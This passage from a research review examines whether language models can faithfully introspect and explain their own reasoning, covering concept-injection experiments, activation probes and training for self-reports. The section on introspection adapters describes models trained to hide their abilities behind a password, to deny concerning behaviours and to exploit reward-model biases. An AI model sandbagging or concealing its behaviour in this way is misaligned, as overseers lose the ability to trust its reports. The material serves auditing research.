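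Average similarity was 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones. Reports depended most on layer 38 in both kinds of model. Choices also depended most on layer 38 in the faithful models, but on layer 49 in the unfaithful ones. A direct intervention supported these estimates. The researchers switched on only the parameter groups that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the other task's behaviour returned. Faithful models needed between an eighth and a twelfth as many groups as unfaithful models to recover the same amount.

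The measure separates groups better than individual models, because similarity varied widely among the faithful models and their scores overlapped with the others'. Every faithful model was also built on a version with three times as much training, which might make the two patterns more similar for reasons unrelated to reporting. Atkinson and colleagues partly avoided this confound by comparing 100 characters within the early version, whose reports were accurate for some characters and not for others. Similarity was higher for characters that the model described accurately, but the correlation was only 0.197 (95% confidence interval 0.006 to 0.375).

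They also repeated part of the work on Google's Gemma-4-31B. Accurate reports were again associated with preferences in earlier layers. In each run, though, the reports either improved along with the choices or stayed poor, rather than becoming accurate late in training.

These results are evidence that what drives a faithful model's choices is not completely separate from what it says about them. But the model could still be relying on stored knowledge, if it uses the same stored preference to choose a condo and to describe its taste in condos. Its report would then be grounded, because changing the preference would change both the choice and the report, but the model would not have observed itself deciding. The reports of some faithful models with low similarity scores may not even be grounded. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that such a model could be a "correct confabulator", whose reports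 are accurate but do not come from the process they describe.

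## Does reporting on activations show that a model monitors its own states?

A model that correctly reports a preference may only be repeating something it has stored about itself. Researchers can reduce this problem by asking about the activations in one run, which the model can't have memorised. Some compute a label from the activations and ask the model to predict it. Others add a vector to the activations and ask the model whether it detects anything.

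### Predicting labels computed from activations

Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, used short descriptions of everyday behaviour, such as "I told my baby I hated her when she cried". They recorded a model's activations for these sentences and trained a linear probe to separate wrongdoing from harmless behaviour. The probe gives each sentence $x$ a score

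$$s(x) = \langle w, h(x) \rangle$$

where $h(x)$ is the activation and $w$ the direction that the probe learned. The researchers divided the scores into a high and a low group and used the group as the label. The model then read labelled sentences in its prompt and predicted the labels of new ones. In another version, $w$ was a principal component, one of the directions along which the activations vary most. The models often predicted the labels correctly, and Ji-An and colleagues took this as evidence that they can monitor their own activations.

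However, a model could do this without monitoring its own states. If high scores mostly go to sentences about wrongdoing, the model can learn that pattern from the examples. To separate the labels from the sentences' meaning, Singh and colleagues randomly shuffled the ethical labels before training the probe. The new probe's direction is arbitrary, but every sentence still has a definite score along it, which a model with access to its activations could in principle learn to predict. The accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B dropped close to what a model would get by always choosing the more common label.

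For the principal components, Singh and colleagues trained probes on input embeddings, the numbers a model looks up for each token before its first layer runs. Given the same number of examples, these probes matched or outperformed the Llama models, so the text alone is enough to predict the labels.

A defender could reply that an arbitrary direction is an unfair test. Ji-An and colleagues compare their results with neurofeedback, in which people watch a live signal from their own brain and learn to control it. People learn this more easily when the signal follows patterns their brain already produces, and a random direction in a model's activations may not match any such pattern. Singh and colleagues' results are compatible with this reply, since they show that the original success did not require privileged access but leave open whether models have it.

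Singh and colleagues also re-examined an experiment from *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026). In the experiment, a prompt contradicts something the model knows, for instance by citing the Encyclopedia Britannica for the false claim that Fiat made the Infiniti QX. The original researchers used Patchscopes to turn each activation from the model's reply into text, and counted how often that text mentioned Fiat or Nissan. They sorted these counts into three levels and asked the model to predict the level from 30 labelled examples. Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 27B were right in 42% to 54% of cases. Singh and colleagues' probes, which were given only the input embeddings of two names, such as "Infiniti QX" and "Fiat", were right in 50% to 57%. The probes had many more training examples, so this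 doesn't show that the models relied on the names, but it does show that the names alone are enough to reach similar accuracy.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues had also inserted an activation for the false answer without changing the text, and the model's predictions shifted accordingly. Singh and colleagues reply that if the model was computing its prediction from the names, inserting an activation for one of them would shift the prediction in the same way.

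The same difficulty affects experiments in which models try to raise or lower such a score. *In-Context Neurofeedback* argues that earlier studies of this kind did not ensure privileged access, because a model can learn from the conversation which sentences score well and write more of them. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) addresses this by having a different model write some of the sentences. The other model can also learn from the conversation, but it can't use the first model's activations to choose sentences.

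### Noticing an injected concept

Lindsey avoided the problem by changing the activations without changing the text. To get a vector for a word $c$, Lindsey recorded a Claude model's activation just before it replied to "Tell me about $c$" and subtracted the average for other words. The prompt for the experiment told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On some trials, Lindsey added the vector at one layer, from just before the question until the end of the reply:

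$$h_{\ell,t} \leftarrow h_{\ell,t} + \alpha v_c$$

Here $\alpha$ is the strength of the injection. A trial counted as a success only if the model replied coherently, claimed to detect an injection before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models Lindsey tested never claimed to detect one.

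Most injections therefore went unreported, sometimes even when they visibly affected the reply. After an injection of "ocean", one answer was "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Stronger injections often produced garbled text.

An injection might make a model more inclined to say yes. Lindsey tested this by injecting the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no, and found no increase in yes answers. A "bread" vector makes the word "bread" more likely, but it has no obvious connection to the claim that someone has injected a thought, so Lindsey argues that the model must have registered something about its own state before answering. For much the same reason, Morris and Plunkett consider detection the strongest existing test against causal bypassing. Lindsey acknowledges that the experiment doesn't directly show a second-order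 representation. One explanation Lindsey offers is a mechanism that responds when activations differ from what the model would normally compute in that context.

In another experiment, Lindsey put an unrelated word, such as "bread", in the model's reply and asked only whether it had meant to say that. Opus 4.1 usually called the word an accident. When Lindsey also injected the "bread" vector into the activations for the preceding text, the model more often said it had meant the word. Injecting the vector after the word had no similar effect, so the model seems to have compared the word with its earlier activations. The injection worked best at a different layer from the one that worked best for reporting injected thoughts, which suggests a separate mechanism.

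### Can models tell an injection from a manipulated prompt?

A model that detects concept injection better than chance has privileged access relative to someone who reads only the conversation, because the text is the same with and without the injection. But the injected trials were the only unusual ones in Lindsey's experiment, so a model that detected only that something was unusual would score the same as one that recognised that its activations had been altered.

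Singh and colleagues separated the two by adding a "gaslight" condition, in which they changed only the prompt. They placed instructions such as "You are obsessed with olives" and "Think about olives constantly" before the usual description of the experiment. These instructions may well put the model in an unusual state, but the researchers added nothing to its activations.

When the models could answer only that a thought had been injected or that nothing had happened, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern of few false alarms and some correct detections. They also often reported an injection when the prompt had been manipulated. Gemma-3-27B reported an injection on none of the normal trials, 10.9% of the injected trials and 48.5% of the trials with a manipulated prompt.

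This result is weaker than it looks, because the models had no way to say that the prompt had been manipulated. A model that has just read that it can't stop thinking about olives might reasonably choose "injected thought" over "nothing". Singh and colleagues therefore also ran the experiment with a third option, prompt manipulation. Every model that had reproduced Lindsey's pattern failed to distinguish the conditions reliably. Qwen3-32B mostly answered that nothing had happened. With one wording of the question, Llama-3.1-70B performed near chance and chose "injection" too often. With the other, its answers were as follows, in per cent:

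| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injection" | "Prompt manipulation" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 66.1 | 11.7 | 22.3 |
| Injected a vector | 21.5 | 40.2 | 37.6 |
| Manipulated the prompt | 55.0 | 17.3 | 27.7 |

Llama called injections prompt manipulations almost as often as it called them injections. But it answered "injection" more than twice as often after an injection as after a prompt manipulation, so its answers carried some information about which had happened. Results varied widely between concepts, and the researchers reported results from the layer and strength at which each model did best, which may overstate the models' ability.

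Lindsey tested Claude, but its activations are available only inside Anthropic, so Singh and colleagues also had to use different, open models. Llama-3.1-70B did best with injections at layer 2 of 80, and Qwen3-32B at layers 4 and 8. A change that early is close to changing the input itself, so it may be harder to tell apart from a manipulated prompt than an injection two thirds of the way through the model, as in Lindsey's experiment.

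Singh and colleagues conclude that the injection test doesn't establish introspection, but they don't conclude that models are incapable of it. Even a model that passed their test might lack the second-order representation they require, since it could have learned to recognise some sign of the injections.

### Detecting an injection without knowing what it is

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two much larger open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of its coherent replies and Llama in 31.7%. Neither model reported an injection in the trials without one (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). The rate at which they correctly identified the concept never exceeded 14% at any layer.

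The wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concept. About 75% of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. Lederman and Mahowald argue that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. On this view, the models sometimes name the right concept because the injection makes them talk about it anyway.

Three further results support this view:

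- When the researchers replaced the model's "Ok" earlier in the conversation with the concept's name, correct identification rose more than detection at every layer.
- When they stopped the injection before Qwen began its reply, detection hardly changed, but Qwen mentioned the concept much less often if the injection had been in a middle or late layer.
- Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the reply, while correct ones took between 15 and 43 words, depending on the layer.

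The content of a correct report is therefore weaker evidence of introspection than its first word.

Even whether a model says "yes" depends heavily on the question. When Lederman and Mahowald injected a vector into a model, at many layers it said yes as often when asked whether another model had received one as when asked about itself. At one of the layers where this didn't happen, and at the highest injection strength, Qwen still said it felt that it had hands in 29% of trials and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16%. Since it reported its own injections more often than it gave either of these answers, the researchers conclude that some of the effect is genuine.

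In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers went further. The model gave more reports when asked about itself than when asked about another model, and they took this gap as evidence of direct access. They lost confidence in this after finding that longer questions about the model itself also produced few reports, so prompt length might explain the gap. When they used a shorter question about another model, the gap shrank but often remained.

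### The mechanism behind detection

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, studied the internals of Gemma-3-27B to find what produces the "yes". Without an injection, features in the later layers that they call gates pushed the model to answer no. An injected vector activated many weaker features in the layers just after the injection, and these suppressed the gates. Different concepts activated different weaker features, but these acted on a common set of gates.

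To test whether the gates mattered, the researchers injected a concept and reset the gates to the values they have without an injection. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' values from runs with an injection into runs without one made the model report an injection in up to 25.1% of trials. Resetting the gates had a smaller effect on naming the concept. When the researchers started the model's reply with a claim of detection, it still named the concept in 46% of trials, compared with 58% before the reset. This fits Lederman and Mahowald's finding that detection and identification can occur separately.

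The circuit also makes a simple bias towards "yes" less likely. If injections worked by pushing activations along a single "yes" direction, a vector and its opposite could not both trigger detection. Macar, Yang and colleagues injected the difference between two concept vectors, and also its opposite. Both triggered detection for 23.3% of pairs of easily detected concepts.

These experiments show that the model's reports depend on its activations through a fairly elaborate mechanism. They don't show whether the model represents its own state, because the researchers describe the mechanism as anomaly detection, which is also Singh and colleagues' explanation. Gemma-3-27B is the same model that reported an injection after nearly half of the manipulated prompts. Measuring its gates on those prompts would be informative, because if the prompts suppress the gates too, the circuit probably responds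 to unusual states in general.

In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) examined how demanding such a task is. They used OLMo 3 32B, an open model with published checkpoints from every stage of training. They added a vector to the model's activations for one of nine sentences, then asked it which sentence they had altered. A tendency to say yes could not help, and guessing would be right 11.1% of the time. They compared the model's answers with those of a linear probe trained on its activations.

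Early in training, the probe was 98.3% accurate, while the model was still at chance. By the end of pretraining, before any training as a chatbot, the probe's accuracy was 99.1% and the model's was 89.6%. These figures are for very strong injections at the first layer, a setting the researchers chose after looking at the results. When they moved the injection to layer 6, the model's accuracy was only 37.7%.

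The altered sentence left a detectable trace even in networks with random weights. With a still stronger injection, a probe could identify the sentence 31.5% of the time from a token just after the list, and 21.5% of the time from a token 256 positions later. A model that has learned to read such a trace can report something true about its activations, but this is weak evidence that it could explain its reasoning. The probe was also more accurate than the model, so anyone who can read the activations doesn't need the model's report here, although the probe required labelled examples and the model did not. Rubin and colleagues caution that the model may not use the same information as the probe.

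### What training adds

Models can detect injections much better than they do by default. When Macar, Yang and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations that makes it refuse requests, detection of weaker injections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. In another experiment, they trained a single vector on examples of correct reports and added it at one layer, which raised detection of new concepts by about 75 percentage points without adding false positives. One added vector is unlikely to have created a new detector, so the researchers think it mainly made the model more likely to report what it could already detect.

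Some earlier training seems necessary, though. Before Gemma was trained as a chatbot, about 40% of its answers reported an injection, whether or not there was one. In OLMo, the difference between injected and normal trials first appeared after training on pairs of better and worse answers. Training on good answers alone did not produce it.

A model can learn to report a change in its activations very reliably. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven models to detect and name concepts injected into their activations. On 121 concepts that had not appeared in training, their best model, Qwen2.5-32B, detected 95.5% of injections, up from 7.9% before fine-tuning, and named the concept correctly in 71.2% of trials. None of the seven models produced false positives.

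What the models learned was narrower than these figures suggest. The researchers tested Gemma-2-9B on vectors of the same size that they had computed in other ways. Similarity here is the cosine between a vector and the kind used in training, with 1 meaning the same direction:

| How the researchers computed the vector | Similarity to training vectors | Detection (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Difference of averages, as in training | 1.000 | 89 |
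| Logistic regression | 0.856 | 91 |
| Ridge regression | 0.699 | 64 |
| First principal component | 0.287 | 1 |
| Random direction | 0.002 | 0 |

Fonseca Rivera and Africa conclude that training produced a "geometric detector", which is sensitive to certain directions, rather than a general anomaly detector. The training data may have encouraged this because they included random vectors as well as concepts. Singh and colleagues tested models without fine-tuning because they were concerned that it might install a mechanism for a single task, and the near-zero detection of dissimilar vectors supports that concern. However, the original Gemma already transformed injected vectors in a similar way, so fine-tuning appears to have redirected an existing computation towards reporting.

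The training also lowered Gemma's score on MMLU from 73.9% to 51.1% and its score on a test of school mathematics from 82.8% to 13.0%. When Fonseca Rivera and Africa injected vectors that favoured wrong answers to factual questions, all five models they tested gave those answers more often after the training than before. This is partly because the original models often produced nonsense under strong injections, while the trained ones stayed fluent. But the trained models did not correct their answers using whatever allowed them to report an injection.

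## Does training on one kind of self-explanation carry over to others?

Fonseca Rivera and Africa's models learned to report one kind of injected vector but missed most vectors that pointed in other directions. Training on self-explanation could turn out to be just as narrow. Researchers often write that a trained ability "generalises", but the word covers very different distances. Suppose a model has learned to say whether removing "Hint: B" would change its answer to an exam question. Researchers could then test it on:

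- new examples, such as other exam questions with the same hint
- a new format, such as explaining its answer in its own words instead of saying yes or no
- a new task, where they still ask whether a cue changed the answer, but the cue is a professor's opinion or the model is diagnosing patients
- a new kind of question, about a different fact, such as why the model refused a request

Success on new examples shows only that the model hasn't memorised its training answers. A developer who wants to ask about unexpected behaviour needs the model to succeed on new kinds of question, because nobody can collect training answers about behaviour nobody has noticed.

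### Changing the format

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, tested whether training in one format improves explanations in another. They used two older models, Tulu-2 7B and 13B, on tasks such as judging the sentiment of tweets. If a model gives text $x$ the label $\hat{y}$, the influence of a word $w$ is

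$$I(w) = p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid x_{-w})$$

where $x_{-w}$ is the text with $w$ blanked out. The researchers trained the model to identify the most influential word in one of three formats. For "I hate waking up early", it could name "hate", copy the sentence with "hate" blanked out, or rewrite it as "I love waking up early". An explanation counts as faithful if making the edit changes the model's answer.

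On tweets, training raised the 13B model's share of faithful explanations from 14.0% to 25.5% for naming the word, from 11.0% to 20.4% for blanking it out, and from 30.3% to 59.5% for rewriting. Training on the correct sentiment labels instead barely changed the scores or lowered them. The gains carried over between formats, so a model trained only to name the word also became better at blanking it out or replacing it.

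The model therefore learned more than a particular wording. However, all three formats express the same fact, and most explanations in two of them still failed the test. The influential word in a tweet is also often obvious. Doi and colleagues did not train a different model to explain the same target, so they can't rule out that the improvement came from learning which words usually matter.

Transfer from yes/no answers to free explanations is harder. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) inserted either a single word or an opinion, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", into the text a model reads and recorded whether its answer changed. In one example, the model reads that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report and answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. If the text says that Jordan "secretly" stayed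 late, the model answers that Jordan wanted to take credit.

They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B in two ways. In supervised training, the models learned to say yes or no when asked whether the insertion had changed their answer. In reinforcement learning, they wrote free explanations and received the reward

$$r = \mathbf{1}[\mathcal{M} = \mathcal{I}]$$

The test score is the correlation between $\mathcal{I}$, which is 1 if the insertion changed the answer, and $\mathcal{M}$, which is 1 if the explanation mentions the insertion. If each is 1 in half of the cases, a correlation of $\varphi$ means that they agree in $(1+\varphi)/2$ of the cases, so a score of 0.664 corresponds to 83% agreement.

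Supervised training on inserted words raised the yes/no scores from about zero to 0.537 for Llama and from 0.110 to 0.552 for Qwen. When asked for explanations, though, these models seldom mentioned the influences they had learned to detect. Reinforcement learning produced explanations that did mention them, with scores of 0.536 and 0.404 for inserted words and 0.664 and 0.607 for opinions. It also worked on datasets the models had not trained on, with scores of up to 0.691. The paper reports the same 0.664 and 0.607 for supervised training on opinions, so one of the two pairs may be a mistake.

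Transfer between the two kinds of insertion was weak. After training on inserted words, Llama scored 0.178 on inserted opinions, equivalent to about 59% agreement. Training on opinions did not help Llama with inserted words, and Qwen showed no transfer in either direction. Cheah and colleagues suggest that Llama partly learned an abstract rule to disclose whatever changes the answer, but they can't explain why the result depends on the model.

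They also determined each insertion's influence only once, using the original model. As they acknowledge, training may have moved the models' answers towards those labels, which would raise the scores without improving disclosure. The paper is inconsistent about whether the final scores use the original model's answers or the trained model's, so the scores may not reflect the trained model's behaviour.

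### New cues and broader questions

Hase and Potts had more success with new cues, perhaps because they trained on six kinds of cue instead of one. The cues included a user's opinion, an outside authority and a leaked answer key. The model rewrote its own misleading chains of thought to admit that a cue had influenced it, and training then made the honest versions more likely and the misleading ones less likely. In one test, a user asked OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last doughnut, and added that the answer was probably no. The trained model reasoned that eating it was wrong, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and answered no.

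The gain of about 35 points is in a measure called G-mean:

$$\text{G-mean} = \sqrt{\text{TPR} \times (1 - \text{FPR})}$$

TPR is the share of answers influenced by the cue that a second model correctly attributes to it after reading the chain of thought, and FPR is the share of uninfluenced answers that it wrongly attributes to the cue. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, TPR rose from 12% to 87%, while FPR stayed below 3%.

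Training also carried over to new tasks. On six cues it wasn't trained on, the model reached a G-mean of 81%, compared with about 67% for a version trained with reinforcement learning but without rewriting. Hase and Potts then trained the smaller gpt-oss-20b only on MMLU questions. Its G-mean rose from 51% to 79% on new MMLU questions, from 55% to 90% on science questions and from 25% to 72% on medical exams.

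Hase and Potts also trained the model on cues that argue against an answer, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect. The model fitted the training questions perfectly, but its G-mean on new questions with the same cues rose only from 53% to 57%. The abstract describes this as a failure to generalise from persuading cues, but the training included dissuading cues too, so the model failed to generalise even to new examples of cues it had been trained on.

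The researchers trained separate models on broader changes to the question, so the gain of about 2 points on those changes does not show transfer either. On two of the four datasets, the second model's predictions improved by about as much when it could not read the chain of thought. The answers there had become more predictable, but the explanations had not become more informative. On the other two, the benefit of reading the chain of thought rose from 1.5 points to 2.4 and 3.0. Hase and Potts found no transfer between cues and broader changes.

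Another of their experiments suggests why broader changes are difficult. They rewarded the model for describing how it would respond to a cue that appeared only in the altered question. The model had no way to predict which cue would appear, so it guessed one of the training cues. Changing "most" to "least" or asking about a different entity creates the same problem, because a short explanation can't anticipate every edit. The small gain may therefore reflect the test more than the model's self-knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues avoided this by naming the edit in the question, and their training on varied edits did carry over to hints.

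### Learning a rule without learning to state it

The models discussed so far all had some training in explanation. In the blog post *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning*, Llama-3.1-8B and gpt-oss-20b learned only to perform a task, without writing out any reasoning. In one task, a table gave a number for each Greek letter and a second table gave a colour for each number. The model saw two letters and had to name a colour. It had to subtract the smaller letter's number from the larger and look up the colour for the result, but the instructions did not include this rule. The tables changed every time, so memorising them would not help.

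The other tasks were sorting numbers, solving chess puzzles and playing Hot Square Capture, an invented game on a four-by-four board where a piece can capture only from certain squares. Accuracy improved on every task, but the models generally couldn't state the rules they had learned. Llama, for instance, made up rules for Hot Square Capture. Both models could explain sorting, although unreliably, and they may just have guessed that the numbers were in increasing order. In a version of the table task that required addition, the models named the correct rule about as often before training as after.

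In another experiment, the models learned to play Hot Square Capture by reinforcement learning and could reason in writing before each move. But their reasoning was incoherent, and they still couldn't state the rules.

Despite these failures, a model might still be able to describe a rule it has learned. The training was narrow, and the models did worse on slight variations of the tasks. After long training on chess, they also lost some of their ability to explain anything about chess, whether or not they had access to their reasoning. Model size may also matter. Atkinson and colleagues trained Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on the choices of fictional characters. All of them learned to choose well, but only the largest began to report the preferences it had learned. The reports of the 4B and 8B models were negatively correlated with their choices.

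### Teaching models to report what they have learned

If learning a behaviour doesn't teach a model to describe it, perhaps practice at describing other learned behaviours would. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, built 682 fine-tuned models with known habits, such as mentioning tidal pools in any context, downplaying fire risks or always choosing the cheapest home. Most of their experiments started from Llama-3.3-70B. They trained a single LoRA adapter $A$ to make each model describe its own habit. If $M$ is the original model and $\Delta_i$ the added parameters that give model $i$ its habit, the loss is

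$$\mathcal{L}(A) = -\mathbb{E}_{(i,x,y)}\big[\log p_{M \oplus \Delta_i \oplus A}(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $\oplus$ means adding parameters to the model, $x$ is a general question such as whether the model has any unusual characteristics, and $y$ describes the habit. Only $A$ changes, so the habits stay as they were. A second round of training favoured accurate reports over invented ones.

$x$ contains no clue to the answer, unlike a question about a hint or a patched activation, so a model that correctly reports an unusual habit has either guessed it or drawn on what fine-tuning changed. With an adapter trained on five categories of habit, Qwen3-14B correctly reported new habits in those categories 77.3% of the time, compared with under 10% without the adapter.

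The adapter was less successful with behaviour that models had acquired in other ways. AuditBench is a set of 56 models with concerning behaviours that their developers trained them to deny. An AI agent investigating these models, with ten guesses for each, made at least one correct guess 59% of the time with the adapter and 53% with the next best tool. More varied training helped much less on AuditBench than on the categories used in training. As Shenoy and colleagues increased the number of categories from one to seven, Qwen3-14B's rate of correct reports on new habits in those categories rose from 20.5% to 64.4%. On AuditBench, the rate rose from 1.9% with one category to 10.0% with five, then levelled off.

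In other tests, the reports were often only partly right:

| What the models had learned | Result with the adapter | What the reports left out or got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| To answer encrypted harmful requests | Identified at least once in 7 of 9 models | The encryption |
| To exploit the biases of a reward model, which scores answers during training | 16 of 52 habits reported, compared with 2 without the adapter | The goal behind the habits |
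| To hide their abilities | 33.0% of responses claimed deliberate underperformance | The subjects and conditions |
| A habit present before the adapter's training | 8% to 10% of reports correct, compared with 22% to 26% for the same habits added later | – |

False reports are a serious problem. With the adapter, 15.8% of responses from similar models that did not hide their abilities still claimed deliberate underperformance. Shenoy and colleagues had no harmless version of Llama for comparison, and they caution that the adapter may have responded to some other shared feature. Reports about the two models that did hide their abilities often repeated details from the adapter's own training, such as a password that would restore normal performance. The adapter also often attributes habits from its training to models that don't have them, especially the original model.

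The adapter's accuracy also depends on its general tendency to report harm. When the researchers added harmless role-play to its training, its average rate of correct reports on AuditBench fell from 40.5% to 25.6%. They suggest that the change made the adapter less likely to report harmful behaviour. Every AuditBench model has a concerning behaviour, so a tendency to report harm is an advantage on that benchmark.

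Shenoy and colleagues write in their conference abstract that the adapter "induces faithful introspection". They are more careful in the full paper, where they do not claim introspection in Binder and colleagues' sense. The model's reports also describe its general habits, not the reasons for particular answers.

The table below compares the results of these training methods:

| Training | New examples | New format | New task | New kind of question |
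|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doi and colleagues: influential words | Yes | Yes | Partly | Not tested |
| Cheah and colleagues: yes/no answers | Yes | No | Little | Not tested |
| Cheah and colleagues: rewarded explanations | Yes | Slightly | New datasets, but hardly any new cues | Not tested |
| Hase and Potts: persuading cues | Yes | Not tested | Yes | No |
| Shenoy and colleagues: implanted habits | Yes | Not tested | Partly | Not the underlying goal |

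Li and colleagues' transfer from features to full activations also counts as a new task, because the explainer still had to describe a vector. The observer trained to predict Qwen's behaviour comes closest to succeeding on new kinds of question, but a model with no training on Qwen did just as well on one of them, detecting lies.

### What two benchmarks measure

A benchmark with many kinds of questions could show how far self-explanation extends. The two most relevant benchmarks measure quite different abilities, and neither asks a model to explain an answer.

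*Me, Myself, and π* introduced Introspect-Bench, which has 796 items in four tasks. In the first, a model predicts a particular word of its own response, such as the third, and scores a point for an exact match. In the second, it predicts how likely it would be to choose each side of an ethical dilemma after reasoning in writing, and the researchers compare this prediction with its average choice over ten such runs. In the third, it reads one of its own responses and picks the question that produced it from several paraphrases. In the fourth, it writes ten clues to a secret word, and a fresh copy of the model tries to guess the word.

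On average, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models predicted it ($p = 0.021$). None was trained on the others' behaviour, so they lacked the comparable data that a test of privileged access requires. The researchers told the models not to reason in writing and say this prevents self-simulation, but a model could still simulate itself internally.

The researchers conclude that strong performance on one task does not reliably transfer to others, because different models lead on different tasks. Llama-3.3-70B was best at predicting its own words (60.4%) but was right about paraphrases only 42.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Across the ten models, the published scores for predicting words and predicting dilemmas have a correlation of about 0.56, while those for dilemmas and paraphrases are almost uncorrelated. Ten models are too few for precise estimates,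 and the clue task adds little because every model scored above 90%. The researchers did not train models on one task and test them on another, so the benchmark can't show whether training would carry over. At most, it shows that some models without this training predict certain facts about their own outputs better than others do, and it includes no questions about activations.

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, instead asked models about their activations. While a model worked on an ordinary benchmark question, Ferrara altered part of its computation, for instance by setting an activation to zero, and asked it whether anything had changed. The controls were unaltered runs, randomly altered runs, and an unaltered copy of the model that saw only the text. None of the eight open models (0.5 to 15 billion parameters) could reliably tell altered runs from unaltered ones.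 Over 11,216 pairs of runs from two of the models, the AUROC was 0.5007, almost exactly chance.

Linear probes distinguished altered from unaltered runs with 95.8% accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B and 75.0% for Mistral-7B, so the activations contained information about the alteration. Ferrara concludes that the failure occurs between the internal state and the verbal report.

The precision of the pooled AUROC is a little misleading, because a model that always gives the same answer scores exactly 0.5 regardless of the number of runs. Qwen2.5-7B supplied about two thirds of the pairs, and in the comparison of all eight models it answered "no" every time. Its stated confidence in that answer, which a yes/no score ignores, did partly distinguish the cases with an alteration from those without one (AUROC 0.647). It averaged 0.62 after an alteration and 0.86 without one.

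The benchmark supports, at most, the conclusion that without special training, these models' yes/no answers don't usefully report the alterations Ferrara made. Ferrara does not extend this conclusion to larger models and says the results bear only indirectly on ordinary computation.

Ferrara also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to report when a random vector had replaced its activations at layer 16 for the first three tokens. The model answered correctly in all 100 runs altered with new vectors and all 100 unaltered runs. But the layer, tokens and question were the same as in training, so this result shows transfer only to new examples.

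## What evidence would establish faithful introspection?

Ferrara's fine-tuned model was right in all 200 runs, which is evidence of accuracy but not of self-advantage, causation or generality. Each of the four claims needs its own test:

| Claim | Test | Result in favour | Result against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Compare reports with experiments on the model as it is now | Reports match both when behaviour changes and when it doesn't | A simple rule does as well |
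| Self-advantage | Give other explainers the same training, information and compute | The copy beats a near-twin and a strong reader of the text | A rival ties on questions hard enough to show a difference |
| Causation | Change the internal state and leave the text alone | The report changes more than after a comparable but irrelevant edit | Behaviour changes and the report doesn't |
| Generality | Ask kinds of question that were not in training | Reports stay accurate | Accuracy falls to that of a simple rule |

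Failing the causal test is less conclusive than failing the accuracy test, because a report that stays the same after one change to the activations may still be affected by other changes.

### What the proposed definitions require

In the essay on introspective interpretability, Li defines introspection by three criteria. The first, self-consistency, requires the model's descriptions to match its behaviour or internal mechanisms. If a model diagnoses acid reflux partly because the user suggested it, the model should report that influence. The second is causality in both directions. Training the model to ignore suggestions should change its reports, and training it to state that it ignores suggestions should make it ignore them. The third, privileged access, requires the model to meet the first two criteria better than another model that has equal resources for training and answering and has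 access to the first model's inputs and outputs.

If changing a model's self-description changed its behaviour, a developer could correct the model by correcting the description. This causal link is less clearly necessary for introspection, since people can report hunger without being able to change it by describing it differently. Li also accepts that training may damage the mechanism behind the reports, so a model that fails after retraining might still have introspected before.

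Under the equal-resources condition, predicting a hint's effect is not enough to show privileged access, however far a model outperforms other explainers. An observer who can run the target can delete the hint, run the target once and read the answer, which takes about as much computation as asking the model to predict the answer. Song and colleagues would reach the same conclusion, because they compare introspection with any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation. A model could meet the condition more easily where the experiment takes more computation, as in Karvonen and colleagues' investigations, which needed 30 responses for each edit.

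Lindsey requires that the internal state influence the report without passing through text the model has already written. Li treats privileged access as a way to measure this, and would allow some written reasoning if another model couldn't reconstruct the explanation from it. Lindsey also requires the report to come from a representation of the state itself, which Li leaves out because it has no obvious practical benefit for interpretability. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) shows how much harder this last requirement is to test than accuracy. The researchers altered activations at a known position and asked the model for the position, so they could score accuracy directly. They offer only indirect evidence that the model's answers came from a representation of the state.

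Singh and colleagues list three properties that would strengthen the case for such a representation without proving it. Suppose researchers find an internal state that seems to represent "the hint decided my answer":

- It should generalise in a way that suits its content. It should also be active when a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key decided the answer.
- Later processing should use it as information about the model's own reasoning, for example by lowering the model's confidence.
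- Researchers should be able to separate it from its usual cue. It should be inactive when the model reads a hint and ignores it.

A state that fails the third test may represent only the presence of a hint. Singh and colleagues compare such cases to the metal strip in a thermostat, which bends with the temperature. Calling the strip a representation of temperature adds little unless the rest of the system uses it as a stand-in for temperature.

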